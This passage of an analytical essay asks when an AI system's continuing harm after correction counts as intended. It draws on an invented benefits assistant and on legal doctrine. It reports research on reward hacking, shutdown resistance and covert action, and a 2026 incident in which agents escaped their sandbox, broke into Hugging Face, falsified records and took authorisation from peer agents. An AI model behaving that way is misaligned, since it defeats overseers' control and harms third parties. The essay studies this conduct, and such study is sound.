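For this reason, Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that relies only on behaviour. The investigator fixes a result and watches whether the agent changes what it does, which would be evidence that the result was among its reasons. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent always makes the best choice, however its circumstances change, and switches actions whenever the alternative is at least as good.

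That last condition matters in the benefits case. With non-payment guaranteed, rejection and approval are both worth 2 to the money-keeping assistant, so it has no reason to switch and might keep rejecting out of habit. An investigator could break the tie with a small bonus for approval, say 0.1. The money-keeping assistant should then approve, because 2.1 is more than 2, while the speedy one should keep rejecting, because 1.1 is less than 2. A language model has no points to add up when it answers, so the bonus would have to be something like a mild instruction to prefer approval when nothing else is at stake.

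Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In one demonstration, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the researchers added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. On their definition, this is evidence that GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help, because it recommended aspirin once help was certain.

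In another demonstration, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopping if the user had already said "banana" but continuing if the user said "apple" instead. The researchers then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first and returned to hinting about the fruit once the user had said it. This is roughly what Bratman's account of planning would predict for someone who intends both an end and the means to it. The example is small, and the researchers supplied the goal themselves, but it shows that the test can distinguish a result a model is working towards from one that it isn't.

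In a less clear case, a user asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that gave instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *so that* the user would learn to make explosives, which is hard to believe. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have recognised them all along, but the word "C-4" led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, in which case teaching him may have been intentional.

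Either way, the added sentence not only guaranteed a result but also gave GPT-4 information or drew attention to it. The same could easily happen in the benefits office. If an auditor adds "payment on this claim is blocked because of suspected fraud", the assistant may change its decision because of the suspected fraud. A neutral note would be better, for example that the payment system is closed and nobody will be paid for this period, whatever the decision. The auditor should also run the files with a note of similar length and tone that guarantees nothing, and repeat every run.

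### The third audit

Before the third audit, the investigator put the chance that the assistant aims at rejections at about 5 per cent. Substitution will raise that figure only if it is much more likely when the assistant has that aim than when one of the other explanations is true. Suppose an assistant that aimed at rejections would have a 0.60 chance of finding the second ground and using it this much. If the correction had missed the mechanism, the chance might be 0.03, since a fault in reading payslips would not obviously lead to doubts about identity. If the cases were too hard, it might be 0.05, because the assistant could sometimes confuse the two grounds. These figures are invented, like those in the first calculation.

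| Explanation | Chance before the third audit | Chance of substitution if it is true | Product | Chance after the third audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant aims at rejections | 4.9% | 0.60 | 0.029 | 44.5% |
| The correction missed the mechanism | 56.3% | 0.03 | 0.017 | 25.8% |
| The cases are too hard for it | 38.8% | 0.05 | 0.019 | 29.7% |

The chance that the system aims at the harm rises from about 5 per cent to about 44 per cent. Substitution is much better evidence than persistence alone because, on these figures, substitution is likely only if the system aims at the harm.

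But an innocent mechanism may also make it likely. Suppose the assistant first gives each file a single hidden score for how doubtful it looks, rejects every file above a cut-off, and only then records a reason from the office's approved list. "Missing documents" and "doubtful identity" would then be two labels for one decision, and removing the first would only move the untidy files to the second. As with the ball in the bowl, the assistant would still be reaching rejection by the same route rather than finding a new one.

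A hidden score is one way a correction can miss the mechanism, so the chance of substitution if the correction missed it might be 0.50 instead of 0.03. With the same audit data and the other figures unchanged, the chance of an aim falls to about 9 per cent, and the chance that the correction missed the mechanism rises to about 85 per cent. An investigator who doesn't know how the assistant picks its grounds, and who thinks a hidden score is as likely as not if the correction missed the mechanism, would use a figure about halfway between 0.03 and 0.50 and put the chance of an aim at roughly 15 per cent.

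The auditors could test this by taking files that the assistant now rejects for doubtful identity and tidying them up, with clean scans and typed forms but the same facts. If a hidden score for untidiness is causing the rejections, most of these claims should go through, whereas an assistant that aims at rejections should look for another reason to reject them. The auditors could then remove the "doubtful identity" label as well. If the assistant started asking claimants for one document after another until they gave up, it would be avoiding payment in a different way, which would be much harder to explain by a label. The neutral note about payments is another check, since a score for untidiness should not depend on whether anybody gets paid.

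None of these checks is decisive alone. A hidden score might respond to something other than untidiness, and a cleaned-up file might be easier to read as well as tidier. But several of the checks should give different results depending on whether a hidden score or an aim causes the wrongful rejections. The investigator can therefore learn more by running them for a few days than by auditing another thousand claims, which would probably show about fifty wrongful rejections again.

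### Beliefs, desires and the observer

Some philosophers doubt that there is an objective fact for such tests to find. Okasha points out that Mayr and Nagel both assumed that goals are a real feature of the living world, and asks whether people might be projecting goals onto it. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examine attempts to detect goals in AI systems from their behaviour and from their internal states. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

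They may be right about the word "goal", and the man with the new shoes shows how a judgement can depend on which alternatives the observer chooses to compare. But some of what an auditor needs is less open to interpretation. An auditor can count approvals to see whether the assistant approves more claims when nobody will be paid. Two auditors could agree on the count and still disagree about whether to call non-payment the assistant's goal, and the count would be more useful in their report than the label.

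The tests also don't show whether the assistant believes or wants anything. A torpedo passes Rosenblueth and colleagues' test without wanting to hit a ship. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) treats a beetle steering by polarised light as goal-directed, and holds that goal-directedness doesn't require intentionality, meaning a mental state about the goal. By contrast, the philosopher Andrew Woodfield argued that our core concept of a goal involves wanting it, and that we extend the concept by analogy to things whose inner states are enough like wants. Nagel thought the analogy hopeless for a tadpole turning into a frog. It's less obviously hopeless for a language model that plans to get "monkey" before "banana", but the banana test doesn't show that the model wanted either word.

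An agent's beliefs cause more practical trouble than its desires, because what it intends depends on how it sees the situation. Ward and colleagues retell an example in which Louis is driving to kill his uncle, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him then. Similarly, an assistant that rejects a valid claim may not represent the claim as valid, or represent that a person will go without money. If so, it could aim to reject claims without aiming to cause anyone hardship.

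Ashton is hopeful that investigators can settle such questions by looking inside the system. He quotes a trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off", and remarks that one can look inside an algorithm. This is true of a program that stores an explicit estimate of what each action will cause. But he concedes that some learning systems never predict the results of their actions, and Ward and colleagues turned to behaviour because, they say, it is difficult to examine how real AI systems represent the world.

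A panel that finds an aim by these methods can fairly say that the assistant rejects valid claims because they will then go unpaid, and that a new instruction or a missing label is unlikely to stop it. But no test using notes, bonuses and tidied files can show whether the assistant is conscious of anything when it does so. The finding therefore falls short of purpose, the Model Penal Code's highest level of culpability, which requires that the harm be the actor's *conscious* object.

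## What AI models do after correction

The benefits assistant is invented, but researchers have told or trained real AI models to stop doing something, then measured what the models did next. Another case, not planned as an experiment, arose in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had to shut its models out of its own computer systems.

Much of this evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an AI model scores well on its task in a way its designers did not want. In an early example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The program had no concept of a race, so it could hardly have been defying its designers. Language models are harder to excuse because they can usually describe what their designers want.

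### Telling a model not to cheat

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, gave programming and research tasks to OpenAI's model o3 and had scoring programs mark the results. One task asked for a fast piece of code. o3 found the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and submitted it, so its code seemed to take almost no time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from a second set. In the second set, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have given it the idea to cheat.

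After o3 produced its plan for the fast code, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so it may not always have recognised a cheat.

METR tested whether instructions would reduce o3's cheating on one task. It added four different instructions to the prompt in turn, ran o3 twenty times with each, and counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a "nearly negligible effect", and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46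 to 88 per cent. METR could therefore have missed a moderate improvement, but not an instruction that stopped the cheating.

This is the with-and-without comparison suggested earlier for the benefits office. METR's version also rules out two common explanations for continued harm, that the correction never reached the system and that the system couldn't follow it. The instruction was in the prompt, and o3 could always have obeyed it by submitting slow code and accepting a poor score, whereas an assistant that can't read photographed payslips has no similar way to comply.

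It is less clear what o3 was aiming at. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat in training, when cheating was rewarded, and kept cheating in similar settings. That might be just a habit, like the CoinRun agent's habit of going right. In many runs of one task, o3 tried to read answers that it wrongly assumed someone had left for it. But elsewhere it fitted its cheat to the particular scoring program, which looks like Nagel's plasticity. A high score therefore looks like o3's goal, at least in the behavioural sense. The user's loss doesn't look like a goal, because the cheat would have worked just as well if the user had also received fast code.

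METR also considers a more charitable reading, on which o3 treats such tests as a game where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. The story about the scientists was contrived, and o3 may have seen through it. People behaved differently on METR's tasks, though. METR paid them more for higher scores, and it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models do. (They could also cheat by starting the clock late, and on rare occasions they did.)

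### Models told to allow a shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether models would let themselves be switched off. Each model worked through simple problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, the researchers told it that its next request would run a script that shut it down. They counted it as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

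Palisade tried progressively clearer instructions, from asking the model to please allow the shutdown, to saying that it must, to adding that this took priority over every other instruction. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's earlier post, reported that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't end it in OpenAI's models. Models were also consistently less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. An office that moves a correction into the system prompt to give it more weight may therefore make the model less likely to follow it, and should test both positions.

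Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the same set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning showed confusion about priorities rather than a will to survive. The model took finishing the problems to be its main goal and circumvented the shutdown in a misguided attempt to achieve it. Once the prompt explicitly gave priority to complying with the shutdown, the model stopped resisting. The two teams' results differ on how completely a clear instruction prevents resistance, perhaps because of small differences in wording, to which Palisade found the models sensitive.

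Their interpretations are closer than their titles suggest. A member of Palisade's team has since agreed that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks rather than a general wish to survive, but thinks researchers still understand models' motives too poorly. A model told to finish a task has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. That reason ends with the task, whereas a general desire to keep running would continue.

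Like Ward and colleagues' coffee-fetching robot, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its problems may intend to stay on as a means of finishing them, without any drive to survive. But if the prompt gives the model two instructions and doesn't say which takes priority, choosing the wrong one is a mistake about priorities rather than a refusal. The best evidence of refusal is therefore how often models still resist under the clearest instruction.

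*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but argues that most of Palisade's results for twelve of the thirteen models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether the evidence supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when the consequences would be catastrophic. Similarly, one vivid refusal by the benefits assistant would show that it can refuse, but not how many of the 54 wrongful rejections were refusals.

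### Training a model to stop

Training should correct a model more thoroughly than an instruction does, because training changes the model's weights. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The models learned to reason about written principles before acting. On 26 tests unlike the training material, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and o4-mini's fell from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

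That is a far larger effect than METR got from instructions, but the trained models also wrote more often that somebody might be testing them. The researchers showed that this awareness itself lowers the rate of covert action. Some of the improvement may therefore come from awareness of being tested, and the tests can't measure exactly how much.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12 per cent of runs. Ordinary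 safety training then made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when working on longer tasks by itself.

A stranger remedy, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, worked better. The model cheated as much as before, but most of its wider misbehaviour disappeared. It apparently learned something different from cheating with permission than from cheating against a rule. This may be the closest any experiment has come to supporting the constitutive reading, because it suggests that prohibiting an act changes how committing it affects the agent. But a change in the model's later conduct doesn't show that the original cheating had a different aim.

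Training a model against the visible signs of a behaviour can leave the behaviour in place. Penalising a model when a detector catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the detector misses, so METR advises developers who detect a cheat to repair the scoring program instead. If the blatant cheating stopped, METR would want to investigate further before believing that the problem was solved.

### Aim or error

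A model that fails after correction may not fail in a consistent direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al., 2026) divides models' errors over repeated attempts at the same problems into bias, the error a model makes consistently, and variance, the scatter between attempts. It found that the longer the models reasoned, the more of their error came from variance.

The division is easy to apply to the benefits office. Suppose the assistant rejects a particular valid claim with probability *p* each time it sees the file, and count each wrongful rejection as an error of 1. The average squared error is then *p*, which splits into

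*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the consistent part and the second is the scatter, so scatter makes up 1 − *p* of the total error. That is 5 per cent for a file that the assistant rejects 19 times out of 20, and 90 per cent for a file that it rejects 2 times out of 20.

The assistant saw each file only once in the second audit, so the results don't show whether it would reject the same 54 files every time or reject each of the thousand files about one time in nineteen. If rejections varied like this, a different group of claimants would have lost out the next day, and a steady aim at rejecting claims would be a poor explanation. But rejecting the same files every time wouldn't establish an aim either, since an assistant that can't read photographs will fail on the same photographs every time.

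*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) raises a more general doubt by comparing research on scheming AI models with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers were so struck by particular exchanges that they credited the animals with more language than controlled analysis could support. Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers run the same risk when they rely on anecdotes, run too few controls and describe a model's behaviour in terms that assume an intention.

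The warning also applies to lists of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The list shows that the problem extends beyond one company. But nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how often agents had the opportunity to misbehave and behaved properly, just as nobody could judge Lucia de Berk from the incidents on her own shifts.

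### OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026

An AI agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal on its own with software tools. OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. The company switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work alone without internet access, but let them use an internal service that supplied software packages.

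According to OpenAI, the trouble began before this test. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of it, and by 4 July they were using it so heavily that it broke down.

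OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and over two days withdrew a shared credential, closed the weaknesses it knew about and restricted what agents could request. Replacing the old service with a rebuilt one also erased the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July. From 8 July agents reached the internet again and built another message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and afterwards they turned back to OpenAI's network.

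| What changed | What agents did next | Which model | By which route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July: OpenAI repaired and replaced the package service | Reached the internet, rebuilt the message board and entered Hugging Face | Mainly one internal research model, which had also taken part in June; some GPT-5.6 Sol | A new weakness in the same service |
| 13 July: Hugging Face shut the agents out | Gained more control over OpenAI's own systems by 19 July | A second research model had joined in by 19 July | Partly through material that earlier agents had left behind |

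OpenAI responded to an alert on 19 July by stopping ExploitGym, and by 23 July it had stopped work with the research models in that family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. A model that has been switched off cannot repeat the harm, but nobody can observe whether it would have changed its behaviour.

The first row of the table is a clear case of substitution, but the repair changed only the package service, not the model. It gave the agents no message, and those that started work on 7 July had not been through the earlier episode. However, OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the internet were within reach, and that training had a more lasting effect on the agents than a memory of the episode would have had. OpenAI later found that in such training a model had sometimes earned reward for getting round the limits of its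 environment, and that attempts to do so became more common over one of the training runs. The July repair therefore closed a route but left in place a tendency that training had strengthened.

The recurrence alone is weaker evidence of an aim than a single agent's response to an obstacle. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so one was likely to come across any remaining weakness. But on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from accessing the internet, and the same agent then found another way out, which it would have had no reason to do unless it was trying to reach the internet.

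The agents that Hugging Face shut out on 13 July were not clearly notified either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that found their access no longer worked, including one that blamed an overloaded service and decided to wait until it recovered. A person who finds the locks changed can usually guess why, but these agents saw an error message that could have had many causes.

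But the agents had received another kind of correction at the start. The ExploitGym instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness in one target program, and that it would fail if it used any other approach. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to get around it.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

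An agent passed an ExploitGym task by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Agents worked out early on how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how a flag was obtained, so they could have just submitted the flags. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each one. They then spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and they hoped that Hugging Face might hold information about it.

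Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. According to the model, 97 had some interest in the scorer and 89 had some interest in task solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was to understand or reach the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents, and to get solutions or records for about 30 per cent. By contrast, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to separate. In both cases, the agents wanted something that would help them or other agents pass the test, and neither account suggests that they wanted to hurt Hugging Face.

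OpenAI's figures on difficulty support this. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore more than forty times as likely to come up as a solved one. This comparison resembles the test of giving an agent the result in advance. When a task could be solved honestly, agents seldom used the message board, which suggests that they used it to pass ExploitGym and not for its own sake. But agents with unsolved tasks also spent longer searching and had more chances to find the board, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

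The agents' response when the attack seemed unhelpful supports the same conclusion. One of the main organisers on the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to exploit. When other agents found no sign of a connection, it seemed to lose interest, as Terror Bomber would if the school were empty. However, its record ends soon afterwards.

A wish to pass their own tests doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might give the others useful information. One reasoned that its chances were already close to zero, so the sacrifice was rational. Others shared discoveries that could not help their own chances, and described this as helping their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents when given a tool for doing so, and thinks they may have extended the habit to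 a setting where it did not belong.

### Did the agents know better?

One agent reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server", and then named Hugging Face's systems as outside the permission. Another recognised that the attack was beyond the scope of its task but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. These records are evidence against the suggestion in Fortune (2026), written a month before these reports appeared, that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating.

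A few agents refused to take part. One described the break-in as clearly unethical, and another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued with the rest. Such objections rarely made much difference. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some hours before the attack joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

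In two incidents, an agent changed course after receiving a message from another agent. In the first, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be manipulative, so it asked the other agents to consent or veto, and it dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it. In the second, which OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Summerfield and colleagues distrust anecdotes of this kind, but these two make it hard to describe the agents as simply immune to correction, since a message from another agent could stop one of them or restart it. Their more obvious fault was accepting authorisation from an agent that had no authority to give it.

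Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records contained at least one small falsification. This would suggest a guilty mind in a human defendant, but the agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people. The concealment is therefore better evidence that the agents were set on passing the test than that they recognised a wrong and hoped to escape blame.

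In the terms used for people, the break-in was closer to direct intention than to a side effect, because it was a means to the agents' ends. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well be right, but an agent can intend to break in without intending any damage, just as a burglar who wants to read a document intends to enter the house even if he tries not to damage it. The repair costs and the exposure of private data were side effects, and agents that recognised the danger and carried on came close to causing them knowingly.

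The investigators' evidence about motives is especially limited. To read the records, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully. They also couldn't question the research model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, so they couldn't repeat the test after telling that model how the scorer worked. That experiment would have shown whether an agent would still be drawn to Hugging Face once it knew that the flag was enough.

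OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised computer systems during ExploitGym, first in the bare research setting and then with the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold. This seems to contradict METR's finding that instructions hardly affected o3, but OpenAI changed the software as well as the prompt, so the instructions may not account for the whole drop. OpenAI was also evaluating its own model. Still, if a tendency can shrink this much in different surroundings, "the model aims at breaking in" is too broad a description. It is more accurate to say that the model broke in when it had an impossible task, a great deal of time and few safeguards.

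OpenAI's planned corrections address the tendency behind the harm as well as the routes the models took. It says it will reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and teach them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. These corrections will have worked only if later models also behave this way when they think nobody is testing them.

### An exit for the benefits assistant

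The impossible tasks suggest another test for the benefits office. So far the assistant has had to approve or reject every claim, including any it can't decide properly. The office could rerun the fifty wrongly rejected files from the third audit, this time letting the assistant refer a claim to a clerk who decides it the same day.

An assistant that aims at non-payment should go on rejecting them, since a clerk would pay most of these valid claims. An assistant that is merely out of its depth should refer many of them. Suppose the chance that it refers most of the fifty is 0.05 if it aims at non-payment and 0.60 if it doesn't. The investigator who was unsure about the hidden score put the chance of an aim at roughly 15 per cent. If the assistant refers most of the files, that falls to between 1 and 2 per cent:

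(0.15 × 0.05) ÷ (0.15 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.60) ≈ 0.014.

If it doesn't, the chance that the assistant has an aim rises only to about 30 per cent, because an assistant may not detect that a case is beyond its ability. The test is therefore better at ruling out an aim than at establishing one. The clerk must also decide quickly, or an assistant that aims to save money might refer everybody to a queue and still serve that aim.

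The office should also ask its supplier what behavior the assistant's training rewarded. If it rewarded wrongful rejections, perhaps because the developers rewarded agreement with an earlier system that made the same mistakes, then the written instruction conflicted with thousands of earlier training examples. That would give the auditors a good reason to retrain the assistant before sending another instruction, though it would not prove that the assistant aims to reject valid claims.

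## How courts treat harm that continues after notice

Courts seldom treat a harm as intended just because the defendant knew about it and let it continue. More often they reject the claim because nobody has proved the purpose it requires, or they hold the defendant liable for a lesser fault. In American law that fault is often deliberate indifference, which means knowing of a substantial risk of serious harm and failing to take reasonable steps against it. English murder law comes closer to treating foresight as intention, but only when the defendant saw the result as practically inevitable.

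### Foresight of a virtual certainty

The leading English authority is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. Prosecutors accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child, but argued that he had intended to cause really serious injury, which is enough for murder in England. The trial judge told the jurors they could find this intention if Woollin must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

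The Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, said that the phrase "substantial risk" had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. He approved a stricter direction from *Nedrick*, a 1986 case about a man who poured paraffin through a front door and set it alight. Under that direction, jurors may find the intention required for murder only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from the defendant's actions, and that he realised this.

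English judges took nearly forty years to settle on this test. In 1961 the Lords upheld a murder charge against a driver who had killed a policeman clinging to his car, and presumed that the driver had foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed that presumption in 1967. In 1975 the Lords upheld the conviction of a woman who had burnt down her rival's house, killing the rival's children, but the three judges in the majority each gave a different test. Then two striking miners pushed a concrete block on to a road, killing a taxi driver who was taking another miner to work. They said they had meant only to block the road and frighten the passenger, and the Court of Appeal quashed their murder convictions. Lord Steyn could set a high threshold for murder because a judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

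His speech is less clear on whether such foresight *is* intention or only evidence of it. He wrote that under the *Nedrick* direction "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", yet the direction only permits jurors to find intention, and they decide on all the evidence. The LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, summarises a later murder appeal in which the Court of Appeal held that *Woollin* had not laid down a rule of substantive law. The trial judge had gone too far by telling jurors that they could treat intent as proved if each defendant had appreciated that death was virtually certain. Since that appeal, foresight is evidence from which a jury may find intention.

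The foresight could hardly have been evidence that Woollin wanted to injure his son, since the prosecutors had accepted that he did not, so it is unclear what it was evidence of. Perhaps "intention" in murder cases already includes oblique intention, and the jury's freedom protects defendants such as a surgeon who expects a desperate operation to fail. Or perhaps jurors are deciding whether the defendant deserves to be called a murderer. Either way, a warning could supply the foresight. If jurors were given this direction in the case of the man on the balcony, they could find that he intended to wet the sheets of the woman below, but they wouldn't have to. Lord Steyn also cautioned that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law.

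### "Because of", not "in spite of"

Under American constitutional law, a claim that a neutral-looking law discriminates requires more than proof that lawmakers foresaw its unequal effects. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every other candidate, and more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, came second in a 1971 examination for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the rule put her sixth, behind five male veterans. Two years later she came third in another examination, and the rule put her behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had lower scores.

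A federal trial court twice ruled in her favour. It accepted that the legislature wanted to help veterans and had not set out to exclude women, but held that the effect on women was too inevitable to be unintended. One judge compared the law's two effects to the sides of a coin, which must have heads down if tails is up.

The Supreme Court agreed that the legislators must have known most veterans were men, but it upheld the law. It held that a discriminatory purpose means the decision-maker chose or reaffirmed a policy at least partly "because of" its adverse effect on a group, and not merely "in spite of" that effect. Duff makes nearly the same distinction when he says that someone crossed a lawn "despite the fact that" she would mark the snow.

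The word "reaffirmed" matters for harm that continues after notice because it means the Court's test covers renewing a law as well as passing one. The preference dated from 1884, and Massachusetts had since extended it to veterans of later wars. Under the test, a legislature could pass a law innocently and acquire a discriminatory purpose when it renewed the law, just as the finance officer at the benefits office acquired a new reason for keeping the assistant. Knowing the law's effects when renewing it isn't enough to establish that purpose.

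In a footnote, the Court still accepted that when an effect is as inevitable as this one, a judge can reasonably draw a strong inference that the legislators desired it. But it called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The inference failed here because the preference had an obvious legitimate purpose and also disadvantaged many men. Feeney had also conceded that the law was not a pretext for excluding women, so she had to argue almost entirely from its effects.

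The trial judges had also thought that a milder preference would have served veterans well enough. The Supreme Court answered that discriminatory intent either influenced the choice or did not, so the strength of the preference could not make its purpose more or less discriminatory. That correctly describes intent, but refusing a workable alternative can still be evidence of it, and the Court itself accepted that the size of the effect was relevant.

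### What an official must know

Prison cases use the lesser standard of deliberate indifference, which the U.S. Supreme Court defined in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). In 1989, officials moved Dee Farmer, a transgender prisoner, to a penitentiary in Indiana and placed her in the general population. She alleged that another inmate beat and raped her in her cell within two weeks. The trial court ruled for the officials because she had never told them she feared for her safety.

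The Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that an official is liable only if he knows of a substantial risk of serious harm and disregards it. He must be aware of facts that point to the risk and conclude from them that the risk exists. The Court based this rule on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments. In its view, an official who overlooks a danger may be careless, but he has not inflicted a punishment. Deliberate indifference therefore falls between negligence and knowledge, and is equivalent to recklessness in criminal law.

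However, Farmer did not have to prove that she had warned anyone. A jury may infer that an official knew of a risk if the risk was obvious, or if earlier officials had documented it and he had seen what they wrote. Notice is therefore one way to prove knowledge, but a prisoner who never filed a complaint can rely on other evidence.

An official also can't escape liability by avoiding confirmation of what he strongly suspects. The Court gave the example of an official who knows that some diseases are communicable and that staff are using a single needle to give prisoners flu shots. He refuses to listen to a subordinate because he strongly suspects that she will explain the danger. He would still be liable, and so would an official who knew that attacks were common but couldn't predict who would attack whom.

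But he is not liable if he really failed to notice even an obvious risk, if he knew the facts but wrongly believed the risk was trivial, or if he responded reasonably and the harm happened anyway. Federal judges have found the standard hard to apply. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, confirmed that it means criminal recklessness and remarked that the question had "bedeviled" its panels for most of three decades.

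*Farmer* also requires persistence when a prisoner asks for an order to stop a danger. She must show that the officials were knowingly and unreasonably disregarding the danger when she sued, that they still are, and that they will continue to do so. Both sides may use what the officials do after the case begins as evidence. The officials' disregard of the risk must persist, but no injury need have occurred, because the prisoner does not have to wait for an attack before asking a court to prevent it.

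### Keeping to an approach that has failed

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of the County Commissioners of Bryan County, Oklahoma v. Brown* (1997) comes closest to the ordinary complaint that "they were told, and it kept happening". Jill Brown sued the county, alleging that a deputy had used excessive force when he arrested her. According to Oyez's *Board of Comm'rs of Bryan Cty. v. Brown*, she blamed the county because its sheriff had hired the deputy without adequately reviewing his background. A jury found for her, and an appeals court upheld the verdict on the hiring claim alone, but the Supreme Court reversed.

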